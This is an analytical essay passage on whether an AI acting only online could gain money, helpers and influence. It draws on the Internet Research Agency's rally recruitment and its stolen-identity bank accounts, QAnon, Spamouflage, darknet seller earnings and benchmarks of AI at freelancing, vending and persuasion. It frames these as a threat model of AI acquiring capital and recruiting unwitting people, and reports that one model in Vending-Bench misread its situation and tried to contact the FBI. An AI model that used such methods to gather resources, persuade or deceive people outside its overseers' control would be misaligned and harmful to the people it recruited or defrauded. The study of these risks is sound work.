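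It may reappear when the thief wants to spend the money. A bitcoin payment is as irreversible as a mule's final transfer but easier to trace, because it leaves a public record. Exchanges also check identities, and the check on Lin helped to expose him. Bitcoin can also be lost to the authorities. In the Prince Group case, about $15 billion of it, more than any chain of mules could have carried, ended up in the hands of the American government. The yachts and the Picasso indicate that some of the proceeds did reach the ordinary economy, but the group had its own financial business.

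This might be less of a problem for an AI than for a human thief. Rimasauskas and Cazes wanted money they could live on, which had to pass through a bank. An AI would mainly want computing power and other people's work, and could look for sellers who accept cryptocurrency. It would need a facilitator only to buy from sellers who don't, but they supply most of what a large company or an army buys.

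Cryptocurrency also removes some of the offline organisation that Lusthaus and Varese observed, since a fraud paid in bitcoin does not need arrows to collect cash abroad. Chef Nomi had no known local network. Prince Group allegedly took cryptocurrency too, yet it was more tied to particular places than the Romanians were. One developer could launch SushiSwap, but the investment scams needed hundreds of people to talk to victims all day. A fraud's need for offline organisation seems to depend less on how the money moves than on how much human work it takes, which is the part an AI is most likely to replace.

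## Influence campaigns run from a distance

People who try to influence politics from a distance can't measure their success by counting money, as fraudsters can, and accounts of their work often confuse four outcomes. Reach is the number of people who may have seen a message. Engagement is what those people do in response online, such as clicking, sharing or following. Changed opinion means they think or vote differently afterwards, and physical action means they do something offline, such as holding a sign at a rally.

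An online campaign can reach many people and still draw few to its events. In August 2016, Russians posing as American activists used Facebook to advertise a series of rallies called "Florida Goes Trump". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, the advertisements reached more than 59,000 people in Florida, and more than 8,300 clicked on them. But some of the rallies drew only a handful of people, TribLive reports. Nobody measured whether the advertisements changed opinions, and the people who clicked probably supported Trump already.

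### The Internet Research Agency

The Russians worked for the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg with hundreds of employees. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman whose companies had contracts with the Russian government, paid for it. By July 2016 more than 80 employees were working on its American operation, called the "translator project". That September the IRA's budget was more than $1.25 million a month, though this also covered campaigns aimed at Russians and other countries.

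The staff wrote as invented Americans. They worked day and night shifts to match American time zones, and received lists of American holidays so that they could post suitable material on those days. Managers checked whether the posts looked authentic, and told the employee who ran Secured Borders, an anti-immigration page, to criticise Hillary Clinton more.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Mueller Report*, which sets out a special counsel's findings on Russian interference in the 2016 election, cites Facebook's estimate that the IRA's posts appeared directly in the feeds of about 29 million people. The campaign may have reached 126 million people if posts shared by other users are included. Both figures cover two years and count anyone whose feed may have contained a single IRA post, whether or not they noticed it.

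Follower counts are a better sign of interest, because people choose what to follow. When Facebook closed the pages in 2017, United Muslims of America had more than 300,000 followers and Being Patriotic had more than 200,000. On Twitter, an account that claimed to be connected to the Tennessee Republican Party had over 100,000 followers, and Donald Trump Jr. and other members of the Trump campaign repeated its posts.

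The IRA spent little of its budget on advertising. It paid about $100,000 for some 3,500 Facebook advertisements, less than a tenth of one month's budget. Most of the work was writing posts and answering messages, which an AI could do.

### Getting Americans to act

The IRA also organised dozens of political rallies in the United States. Mueller's report to the U.S. Department of Justice describes the usual method. An operator posing as an activist announced the event on a page that already had followers, then sent many of them private messages asking them to come. The operator looked for a coordinator among those who showed interest, claiming to have another commitment or to be in a different part of the country, and told journalists to speak to the coordinator. Afterwards, the IRA posted photographs of the rally on its pages.

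In May 2016 the IRA got an American to stand outside the White House with a sign wishing "Dear Boss" a happy 55th birthday, three days before Prigozhin turned 55. For the Florida rallies, it paid one person to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to play Clinton in a prison uniform. It later paid for the impersonator to travel to New York and wear the costume again. In February 2017, posing as an invented group called Black Fist, it hired a self-defence instructor in New York to teach classes.

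The IRA is the clearest case of strangers arranging physical acts online. By late August 2016, it had a list of more than 100 Americans it had contacted, with notes on their political views and what it had asked them to do. It recruited people with opposing political views. On November 12, 2016, four days after the election, it organized one rally in New York to support Trump and another to protest against him.

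Some rallies drew hundreds of people and others drew few or none. The Trump campaign noticed the Florida events and posted about the one in Miami on the candidate's Facebook page.

The requests were easy to grant because holding a sign is legal and takes an afternoon, and many recruits thought they were helping a cause they already supported. Mueller's investigators found no evidence that any American knowingly coordinated with the IRA. The case therefore doesn't resolve Lee's doubt that an AI could find conspirators who would keep a secret for months, but it shows that some tasks don't need conspirators. The IRA could also check on its helpers more easily than Ross Ulbricht could check on his supposed killers, since anyone at a public rally can photograph it.

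The IRA relied partly on stolen identities to move money. Prosecutors said it used real Americans' social security numbers and dates of birth to open accounts at a US bank and at PayPal, and bought fake driving licences to keep accounts open. It used the accounts to pay for flags, banners and advertisements, and to collect the $25 to $50 it typically charged American businesses for promoting them on its pages. The IRA apparently opened the accounts from Russia, which counts against Patel's suggestion that opening a bank account takes a physical person, although it could only do so by using real people's details.

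The IRA's operation was only partly remote. Its staff shared an office, and its managers met Prigozhin in person. Two employees concealed their employer on their visa applications and spent about three weeks in the United States in June 2014, visiting nine states to collect information and photographs. Another employee went to Atlanta that November.

It is hard to tell how much these trips helped. The earliest rally that investigators found took place a year after the last trip, and one of the most useful pieces of advice on record came online. In 2016 an activist in Texas told a staff member posing as an American to concentrate on "purple states", where either party might win. The staff adopted the phrase and the strategy, and the Florida rallies followed.

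### Whether the posts changed votes

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the campaign changed people's opinions. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users three times between April and late October 2016, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers then collected the 1.2 billion tweets posted in the eight months before the election by every account these people followed, and identified those from accounts Twitter had linked to the Internet Research Agency (IRA). This let them compare the change in each person's views with the number of IRA tweets in that person's feed.

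One percent of the respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposure to IRA tweets, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, respondents had an average of four IRA tweets a day in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many IRA tweets as Democrats or independents, so the tweets mostly reached people who were likely to vote for Trump anyway.

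The researchers found no measurable change in attitudes or votes. People with more IRA tweets in their feeds did not move towards Trump's position on any of eight issues, and did not come to see the two candidates as further apart. The best estimate was that the tweets lowered Trump's support among the respondents by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

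The estimated gain of 0.78 points applies only to Twitter users, who made up about a fifth of American adults. Across the whole electorate, it would come to less than 0.2 points. To win the election, Clinton would have had to overturn Trump's lead of 0.77 points in Wisconsin and win other states she lost.

The study could have missed some effects. It covered only Twitter, not Facebook, where the IRA had its largest groups. It also left out the separate Russian operation that stole and published Democrats' emails. The researchers knew which tweets were in people's feeds but not which ones they read. Exposure wasn't random, so the heavily exposed people may have differed from the rest in ways that hid an effect. About 15 people accounted for most of the exposure, and the results might have been different if the tweets had reached undecided voters instead.

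Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. Once people knew about it, many doubted that the election was legitimate. An influence campaign could therefore do damage without persuading anyone of what its posts said, although the journalists and politicians who discussed it would share responsibility.

The study could not have detected anything like the rallies either. The IRA's list had just over 100 contacts, about one for every million people its Facebook posts may have reached, so a survey of 1,496 people would almost certainly include none of them. A campaign can fail to change public opinion and still find a few people willing to help it, for example by building a cage. An AI that needed helpers would not have to persuade the public, though experiments suggest that it could be good at that too.

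### Who wrote as Q

In October 2017, someone using the name Q began posting on 4chan, an anonymous internet forum. The posts started the QAnon movement, whose followers believed Q was one or more senior people around Donald Trump, or Trump himself. The movement's most radical supporters committed crimes, and some of them joined the crowd that broke into the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

*Who could be behind QAnon?* (Cafiero and Camps, 2023) cites research finding that, apart from their politics, belief in QAnon was the main thing the people arrested at the Capitol had in common. This doesn't show that Q caused the attack. Trump had called his supporters to Washington and spoke to them in person that day, so the crowd had a leader it knew and could see.

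Cafiero and Camps tried to identify Q by comparing the drops with the writing of 13 people whom journalists had named as suspects. They trained a program to recognise each suspect by how often particular three-character sequences appeared in their writing, which reflects habits such as word endings and small common words. The program was right more than 97% of the time on test samples whose authors were known. They then applied it to the drops in chronological order, using overlapping 1,000-word stretches that each began 200 words after the previous one, so that a change of author would show up.

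The best match for most of the drops was a man the researchers call Ron W. For the earliest drops, from before Q moved to a rival forum called 8chan, it was a man they call Paul F. The evidence for Paul F. is weaker, because he stood out only when the researchers included a book of his among the samples. They had reason to include it, since without it the program recognised him largely by his swearing. But the program could only compare the 13 suspects with one another, so its accuracy does not show that Q was one of them.

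An earlier analysis by the firm OrphAnalytics, which Cafiero and Camps cite, also found that two authors had probably written the drops, one after the other. However, the original photographs Q posted all seem to have come from the same camera, and Q posted most pictures from one time zone in Asia. A single person may have run the account, or the camera may have changed hands along with it.

If a new person took over as Q, many followers apparently stayed. Paul F. himself called one of Q's posts the last authentic one, and the writing style changes at about that point, but the movement's most serious consequences came years later. Most readers knew Q only as a name on a forum, and the name and its audience may have mattered more than the writer.

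Promoters also helped make QAnon popular. NBC reporters traced its success to three people, one of whom was Paul F. If he also wrote Q's early posts, it makes little sense to ask whether the author or the promoter deserves the credit, since he was both. Another of the three, Coleman R., ran his own 8chan board and announced an appearance on Infowars, a far-right media outlet that already had its own audience.

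Q's drops were short and cryptic, and the early ones were mostly questions, so followers had to work out the meaning themselves. This made Q's job easier, because the story did not have to be detailed or consistent. It also gave Q less control, since followers could arrive at answers Q had never thought of.

Q is therefore evidence that an anonymous writer can start something that leads to physical action, but weaker evidence that the writer can choose the action. The IRA, by contrast, asked for a cage and got one. Nobody has shown that Q could have persuaded followers to do a specific job or support a cause they did not already favour. AI-written text has also gathered crowds, but an AI trying to get something built or delivered would need the IRA's kind of influence more than Q's.

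### A large campaign with a small audience

Spamouflage has had much less success with Americans than the IRA's campaign did, despite running for far longer. It is a network of fake accounts linked to China that has been active since at least September 2019, according to *Understanding the Communist Party of China's Information Operations* (2021). Google, which calls it DRAGONBRIDGE, disrupted more than 10,000 instances of its activity in the first quarter of 2024. *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024* (Butler, 2024) described it as the most prolific influence operation that Google's threat analysts tracked, but reported that YouTube and Blogger users paid it little attention. The network was already increasingly using AI, but this evidently had not been enough to win it an audience.

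The China-linked network Spamouflage was still trying to influence American politics before the midterm elections of November 2026. Graphika's *The #Americans*, a blog post by a firm that tracks online networks, identified three sets of Spamouflage-linked activity in which accounts posed as American voters. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, saw "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation" and said the network was famously bad at imitating Americans (Tang, 2026, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*). An AI that writes like an American would not have that weakness, but it would still have to give people a reason to follow it.

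One account that Graphika flagged had more than 200,000 followers, about as many as the IRA's Being Patriotic. But it presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture, so its followers had presumably signed up to read about that. Graphika could not tell whether the account had been hijacked, sold or otherwise lost by its original owner. A campaign that takes over an existing audience gains reach at once, but not the trust that the IRA's invented activists had built with people who shared their stated views.

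The number of accounts in a network is an even poorer measure of its influence. In August 2026 X, formerly Twitter, announced that it had found about 200,000 fake Chinese accounts. Zhang (2026) reports in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* that only about 200 of them had posted material meant to influence American debates on AI and energy, and that X did not explain what the others were for. Twitter had suspended a network of about the same size in 2019, when China was targeting the protest movement in Hong Kong.

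Outsiders have few ways to check such figures. DiResta (2026) points out in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that the United States has dismantled some of the bodies that used to counter foreign disinformation, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center. The public therefore depends more on what the platforms choose to publish.

Low engagement matters less when the aim is to silence people. Linvill told Tang that Spamouflage had been more effective at suppressing information. He also said its accounts often attacked and harassed members of the Chinese diaspora. Spam can also bury news that a government dislikes. During protests in China in November 2022, people who searched Twitter for the names of major Chinese cities found floods of pornography and gambling advertisements. In January 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, blamed the Chinese government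 for such floods.

Spam can hide other content even if nobody believes or shares it, so this form of influence depends on volume instead of persuasion. An AI could easily produce the messages, but it would also need accounts to post them from. Bier said that the Chinese government had 5 to 10 million accounts, all registered before X restricted sign-ups. A newcomer, whether a person or an AI, would have trouble collecting that many now.

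## How often such attempts succeed

People know about Spamouflage's failure with American audiences because the network was big enough for Google to track. Estimating how often such attempts succeed requires a list of everyone who tried, including those nobody noticed. Darknet markets come close to such a list, because even a seller with hardly any customers has a public page.

Most darknet sellers have to post parcels, so they are not remote-only humans. But darknet sellers do start a business under a false name among strangers, and some sell only digital goods, such as stolen card details.

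### What darknet sellers earn

In *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, Soska and Christin (2015) copied the pages of 35 markets 1,908 times in total, mostly between 2013 and 2015, and analysed 16 of the markets. They couldn't see payments, so they estimated sales from customers' feedback, which many of the markets required for every order. They counted each piece of feedback as the sale of one unit, at the advertised price recorded closest to the date of the feedback.

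Some advertised prices were not real. A seller who runs out of stock may raise the price to an absurd level, sometimes millions of dollars, rather than delete the listing and lose its good reviews. Soska and Christin therefore ignored any price above $10,000, and any that was more than five times an item's median price or less than a quarter of it. They could check only a few results, including one seller's sales for a single day, which a leaked page put at $3,460 and their method estimated at $3,408.

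Many sellers had accounts on several markets, so Soska and Christin matched names and encryption keys, which reduced 29,258 accounts to 9,386 sellers. About 70% of them never sold more than $1,000 worth of goods, and another 18% sold between $1,000 and $10,000. Only about 2% sold more than $100,000, and 35 sellers passed $1 million. The top 1% made 51.5% of all sales. Half the sellers were active for 220 days or less, though about a quarter stayed for years.

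These figures are probably too low. Dutch police seized the internal database of Hansa, a market they had secretly run, and *Measurement by Proxy* (Cuevas, Miedema and colleagues, 2022) compared it with what researchers could see from outside. Hansa's true sales were $50 million, about four times the estimate from feedback. The gap may be smaller for the markets Soska and Christin studied, because they copied the main ones far more often. But even if every seller's true sales were four times the estimate, most would still have sold less than $4,000.

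A study's results also depend on whom it counts as a seller. Booij, Verburgh and colleagues (2021), in *Get Rich or Keep Tryin’*, reused Soska and Christin's sales data but included only the 2,925 sellers whom they could follow by a published encryption key and who had received feedback. They sorted these careers by the pace of sales over time:

| Group | Sellers | Average sales | Median sales |
|---|---|---|---|
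| Established | 50 | $1,019,144 | $568,018 |
| Challengers | 507 | $214,235 | $102,476 |
| Failed | 2,368 | $15,811 | $3,018 |

Based on these figures, the median for all 2,925 sellers must be above $3,018, but the median in Soska and Christin's full list is below $1,000. Leaving out people who never published a key or got any feedback made the typical seller look at least three times as successful.

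The group boundaries are partly a matter of convenience. A five-group model fitted the data better, but Booij and colleagues rejected it because they wanted each group to contain at least 1% of the sellers. The challengers include a seller called Shiny-Flakes, who took in more than $5.5 million in under nine months before police arrested him, and another who took in about $5,000 in three years.

Payment records show a similar concentration over a longer period. *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces* (Fonseca dos Reis, Teytelboym and colleagues, 2023) used 40 million bitcoin transactions linked to 31 markets between 2011 and 2021. The top 5% of sellers received 81% of the money. About 16% of sellers paid out more bitcoin than they took in, though some of those payments may have been personal spending. The study covers only markets that lasted more than six months and averaged more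 than $15,000 a day, so it leaves out people who sold only on a market that quickly failed.

### The average and the typical seller

Soska and Christin's distribution allows a rough estimate of income. *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?* (Cuevas and Christin, 2024) gives sales estimates for five of the main markets in that data, totaling about $281 million. Divided among 9,386 sellers, that is an average of about $29,900 each. The top 1%, or 94 people, made 51.5% of the sales, about $145 million, or an average of $1.5 million each. The other 9,292 sellers shared the remaining $136 million.

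Sales are not income, because a seller has to pay for stock, postage and the market's commission. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a seller keeps 30 cents of every dollar:

| | Sales per seller | Income per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, average | $1.5 million | $460,000 |
| Other 99%, average | $14,700 | $4,400 |
| All sellers, average | $29,900 | $9,000 |
| Typical (median) seller | under $1,000 | under $300 |

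Hardly any new seller should expect to earn the average income of $9,000, since 88% of sellers sold less than $10,000 worth of goods and would have kept less than $3,000. Without the top 94 sellers, the average would be half as high.

The average would be more useful to someone who owned a share of every seller's business. But someone who backed only 50 sellers at random would have about a 60% chance of missing the top 1%, and would then probably earn much less than the average. An AI that ran many sellers at once would be in the position of an investor, provided the sellers did not all sell the same things in the same way.

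Later markets had averages of the same order. Cuevas and Christin's estimates work out at about $35,900 per seller on AlphaBay, which closed in 2017, and $17,200 on Nemesis, a much smaller market, during 11 months of 2022 and 2023. Like the earlier average, these are a poor guide to the typical seller. According to Booij and colleagues, earlier research on AlphaBay found that 90% of its sellers were unsuccessful.

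### How long markets last

People who run darknet markets face different odds. *Darknet markets ecosystem* (2018), a chart by the European Union's drugs agency (EMCDDA), covers more than 100 markets. They stayed open for just over eight months on average, and 78 did not last a year. Only three lasted more than three years. *Drug supply>>Dark Web*, from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), gives a longer average of one year and four months for 2010 to 2023.

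Part of the difference may be because fourteen of EMCDDA's markets were still open in mid-2017, when it did its count, so their final lifetimes were unknown. One of them, Dream Market, stayed open until April 2019, according to *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019). The averages also depend on how many tiny, short-lived markets each organisation found.

Closing a market can be the most profitable thing its operator does, so a short life does not mean that the operator failed. Soska and Christin recorded why 27 of the 35 markets they studied had closed. In 14 cases the owners had run off with customers' money, or appeared to have. Police had closed seven markets, and the owners of the other six had shut them down voluntarily. Abacus, which UNODC says had more than 70% of bitcoin-based darknet sales, also ended in July 2025 when its operators took customers' money.

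Police accounted for only about a quarter of the market closures that Soska and Christin could explain. Some of the other owners may have been caught later, and others may have escaped with very little money. Judging the business only by prosecutions like those of Ulbricht, Cazes and Lin would make it look more lucrative and more likely to end in prison than it is, because police have more reason to pursue large markets.

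Many markets never made much money. Soska and Christin found that a market either attracted sellers early and then grew quickly, or never took off. They estimated that Atlantis, a competitor of Silk Road, had sales of only $2,000 to $3,000 a day. At the 5% commission that Incognito later charged, Atlantis would have brought its owners $100 to $150 a day, before they paid for servers or staff.

### Victims' losses and criminals' incomes

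The FBI's annual figures make online crime look far more lucrative. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, or about $20,700 per complaint, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026). IC3 attributed $8.6 billion of the losses to investment fraud and another $3 billion to email fraud against businesses, the kind that deceived Google and Facebook.

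Some of that money never reaches a criminal. Security Point Break (2026) reports that IC3's recovery team handled 3,900 cases in 2025, involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and froze $679 million (58%) of it. Those cases made up only about 6% of the year's reported losses, so most thieves did not face a recovery attempt by this team.

Some other losses do not go to criminals. Victims of ransomware, which locks a computer's files until the owner pays, reported losing only $32.3 million in 2025. The FBI thinks the true cost is higher because many victims leave out lost business and repairs. Including those costs would measure the damage more accurately, but the total would be a worse estimate of criminals' incomes because they don't receive the money a factory loses while it is closed.

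The total could also be too low, because, as CyberScoop points out, it includes only crimes that victims reported to the FBI. Nobody knows how many people share the money, so even an accurate total would not show what a typical criminal earns. The average share of $20.9 billion would be $209,000 if there were 100,000 criminals and about $10,400 if there were two million. A few large groups may also take most of the money. The $15 billion in bitcoin from the Prince Group case suggests this, though it may have built up over years and come from victims in many countries.

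Fraudsters also have to pay helpers out of their proceeds, including money mules, programmers and people who answer messages. Much of this work is dull. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, is a study of services that criminals rent to one another, such as networks of hijacked computers. It draws on posts from online forums and interviews with people who ran these services or worked for them. PortSwigger's report on the research, *Life on the wild side is often tedious*, says that burnout, boredom and low pay were common. Interviews can't show what share of criminals have such jobs.

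It has also become easier to enter cybercrime because people can rent tools instead of building or buying them. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring* explains that this reduces the skill required to almost nothing. The remaining work is largely customer service, maintenance and running computer systems. Work that almost anyone can do seldom pays well for long, because newcomers keep arriving until it pays little more than their other options. Florêncio and Herley use similar reasoning in their argument about plentiful stolen passwords.

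An AI would not get bored or burn out, so it might keep running a service that a person would abandon. But if many people had AI systems that could do the same work, the price of that work would fall further. So the dull jobs may be the easiest for an AI to take over but also among the least likely to make it rich.

### Choosing the comparison group

An AI's chance of succeeding at one of these ventures depends partly on which people it resembles. An AI comparable to a randomly chosen darknet seller would have about a 12% chance of selling more than $10,000 worth of goods. Comparing it to the top 1% of sellers makes success certain, but only because everyone in that group succeeded.

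Comparing an AI with the full list of sellers may be too pessimistic. Some of them probably listed one item out of curiosity and lost interest, which an AI told to make money would not do. But people also give up because nobody is buying, and an AI that carried on would not necessarily find customers. Booij and colleagues' challengers had slightly longer careers than the established sellers, with a median of 513 days against 434, but their average sales were only about a fifth as large, so persistence doesn't explain the difference at the top.

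Skilled entrants would be a fairer comparison for a skilled AI, if we can identify their skill before seeing their results. Soska and Christin call a seller successful after more than $10,000 in sales. That threshold is reasonable for studying what successful sellers do, but using the same group to predict an AI's income would introduce survivorship bias. We would first have to show that the AI had whatever set those sellers apart, which might be a reliable supplier or money to buy stock.

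Cuevas and Christin's results suggest that success depends on more than luck. They trained a program to predict which quarter of the sales ranking a seller would end up in. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The program was right more than 40% of the time after a fifth of a market's life had passed, and usually more than 60% of the time after two-fifths. Making money quickly at the start was the best predictor of success, and customers' ratings were less useful.

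This is partly because early sales count towards the final total. Early success may also feed on itself if buyers prefer sellers who already have many reviews, so a lucky first month could look like talent. Still, the program also worked on markets that were new to it, so a newcomer's first few weeks are better evidence about its prospects than the odds for sellers in general, and the same should be true of an AI.

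On three of the eight markets Cuevas and Christin studied, including AlphaBay, sellers who dealt mainly in digital goods were significantly less likely to drop out. Selling digital goods is also the kind of selling an AI could most easily do without help, so the odds for drug dealers might understate an AI's chances of staying in business. But a seller can stay in business without getting rich, and digital goods made up a relatively small share of sales.

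Lawful ventures raise the same problem of whom to count. A survey of freelancers' earnings that leaves out people who never won a job would make freelancing look safer than it is.

Even an AI that matched the best sellers could not count on earning as much as they did. Those sellers made half of all sales partly because most of their competitors were worse. If 9,386 equally good sellers had divided the same $281 million evenly, each would have sold about $29,900 worth of goods.

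## Controlled tests of AI at remote work, business and persuasion

The lower-bound argument assumes that an AI has the abilities that let some person succeed using only the internet. Researchers can test these abilities one at a time by giving AI systems and people the same job and comparing the results.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, mostly work that freelancers have already sold. The projects cover fields such as architecture, product design, video games and data analysis, and most came from people who work through the hiring site Upwork. Each includes a written brief, the files needed for the job, and the finished product that a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

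In the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an AI agent receives a project's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with a professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators judge each project and the majority decides, according to Scale Labs' public leaderboard for the test. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which it does at least as well as the professional.

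When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent automated 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. In 46% of the failed projects the work looked amateurish, and in 36% part of it was missing (for example, a video stopped early).

By July 2026 the best rate was about six times as high. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Early reports, including one in the newsletter Import AI (2026), put Fable 5 at 16.1%, but that figure covered only 218 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Developers have released stronger models since July, so the best agents of December 2026 would probably score higher.

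Some of the improvement came from giving the agents more resources. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project. The newer ones could spend up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would.

If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project and sold only the 15.8% that passed, each sale would have cost about $950, more than the $633 the average project was worth. The real cost was lower, since most projects stayed within the budget. An agent could also take only the kinds of work it does well. The early successes were mainly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. Choosing shorter jobs would not help, because the newer models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer.

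But an agent that cannot tell good work from bad has trouble choosing its work well. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to see whether it could replace the human evaluators. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the humans did. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and misshapen. Anyone who opened the model would have noticed, but the AI judge could not reliably operate the software. An AI running its own business might likewise send out bad work and learn of it only when clients complained.

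This test sets a high standard because it compares the AI on each project with a specialist who had already done the job and offered the work as a sample. No one person could match all those specialists across 23 categories of work, and nobody needs to in order to get rich online. Nakamoto needed to be good at cryptography and programming, but not at animation. The index also leaves out back-end development, the programming that keeps a website running, because evaluators could not easily judge it on their platform. A low score is therefore weak evidence of whether an AI could write the software for Bitcoin or Silk Road.

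In other respects the test is easier than freelancing. The agents did not have to find clients, agree a price, answer questions or provide identity documents. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect higher scores on this and two similar tests to go with greater usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are so self-contained that even very high scores would not mean AI could take over whole professions.

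### Running a vending machine

Running a business also requires making sensible decisions after the first sale. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested whether AI could keep doing this by having it run a simulated vending machine. They chose a business partly because many scenarios of dangerous AI require the AI to acquire capital.

The agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It looked up wholesalers, ordered snacks and drinks by email, and set prices. A language model wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the choice of products. A second AI program stood in for a human worker, stocking the machine and collecting the cash. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

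Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished its five runs with an average net worth of $2,218, and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. One person, who had never seen the task and played for five hours, finished with $844. The human comparison is weak, partly because only one person played. That person's run also covered 67 simulated days, whereas o3-mini kept selling for 86 days on average, so o3-mini's slightly higher total does not show that it ran the machine better.

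Both models also had runs in which they sold nothing, which the averages don't show. In Claude's shortest run, it treated an order as delivered before the goods had arrived, so its instructions to restock the machine failed. Claude then announced that the business was closed, and when the $2 fee kept appearing on its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when such breakdowns happened and when the model's memory of recent events filled up, which suggests that more memory alone would not have prevented them.

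Those results are from February 2025, and the models are long out of date. A newer test, *AutoVend* (October 2026), gives the agent a network of machines that share a warehouse. Each restocking visit costs money, so the agent has to decide which machines are worth a trip. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a program that followed fixed rules for controlling stock. This weakness is odd in systems that some people expect to outwit governments, but it may be easy to fix, because a human manager would normally have software like that and an AI could presumably use it too.

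Both simulations are less hostile than the markets where people made money working only online. In Vending-Bench, the worker who filled the machine had no reason to steal from it, whereas Ross Ulbricht paid for murders that apparently never happened. A dishonest facilitator could easily cheat an agent that mistakes an undelivered order for a delivered one.

### A week of friendly messages

The scam compounds of South-East Asia hold many thousands of people whose job is to befriend strangers by text. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether AI could do that job. The researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations. Most were low-level scammers, and many of those were victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and gained their trust. A smaller group of senior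 staff then took over to get the money.

The researchers also ran a week-long experiment on WhatsApp. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would be chatting with two people, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform in a real scam.

Of the 22 volunteers who finished, about ten (46%) did as the AI asked and about four (18%) did as the human asked. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more than the human and sent it most of their messages. One called it a very good listener, and another found its company "almost addictive".

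The study was small, and the two requests differed, since the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training. A scammer with months of practice, or one who faced a beating for missing a target, might have done better. No one handed over money, either. Still, the AI maintained a personal relationship for a week with people who thought it was human, and it used models that are now well over a year old.

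Criminals had not replaced their workers with AI by the time of the interviews. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues questioned about AI said their operations used ChatGPT every day to translate, polish or draft messages, but none described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than an AI model. Falling prices will probably remove that obstacle.

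### Debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against much stronger human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

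The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for a second round after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
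| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 points |
| AI without limits | about 13 points |

The AI's advantage came from writing more text, faster. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of such claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved.

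Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of the claims were false. This is worrying because an AI committing fraud might lose little by inventing facts.

The AI's advantage extended to small amounts of real money. Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children. After a conversation with a canvasser or an AI, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Giving away a few pence of unexpected money is very different from giving away savings, though.

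When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

### Eight weeks of hints

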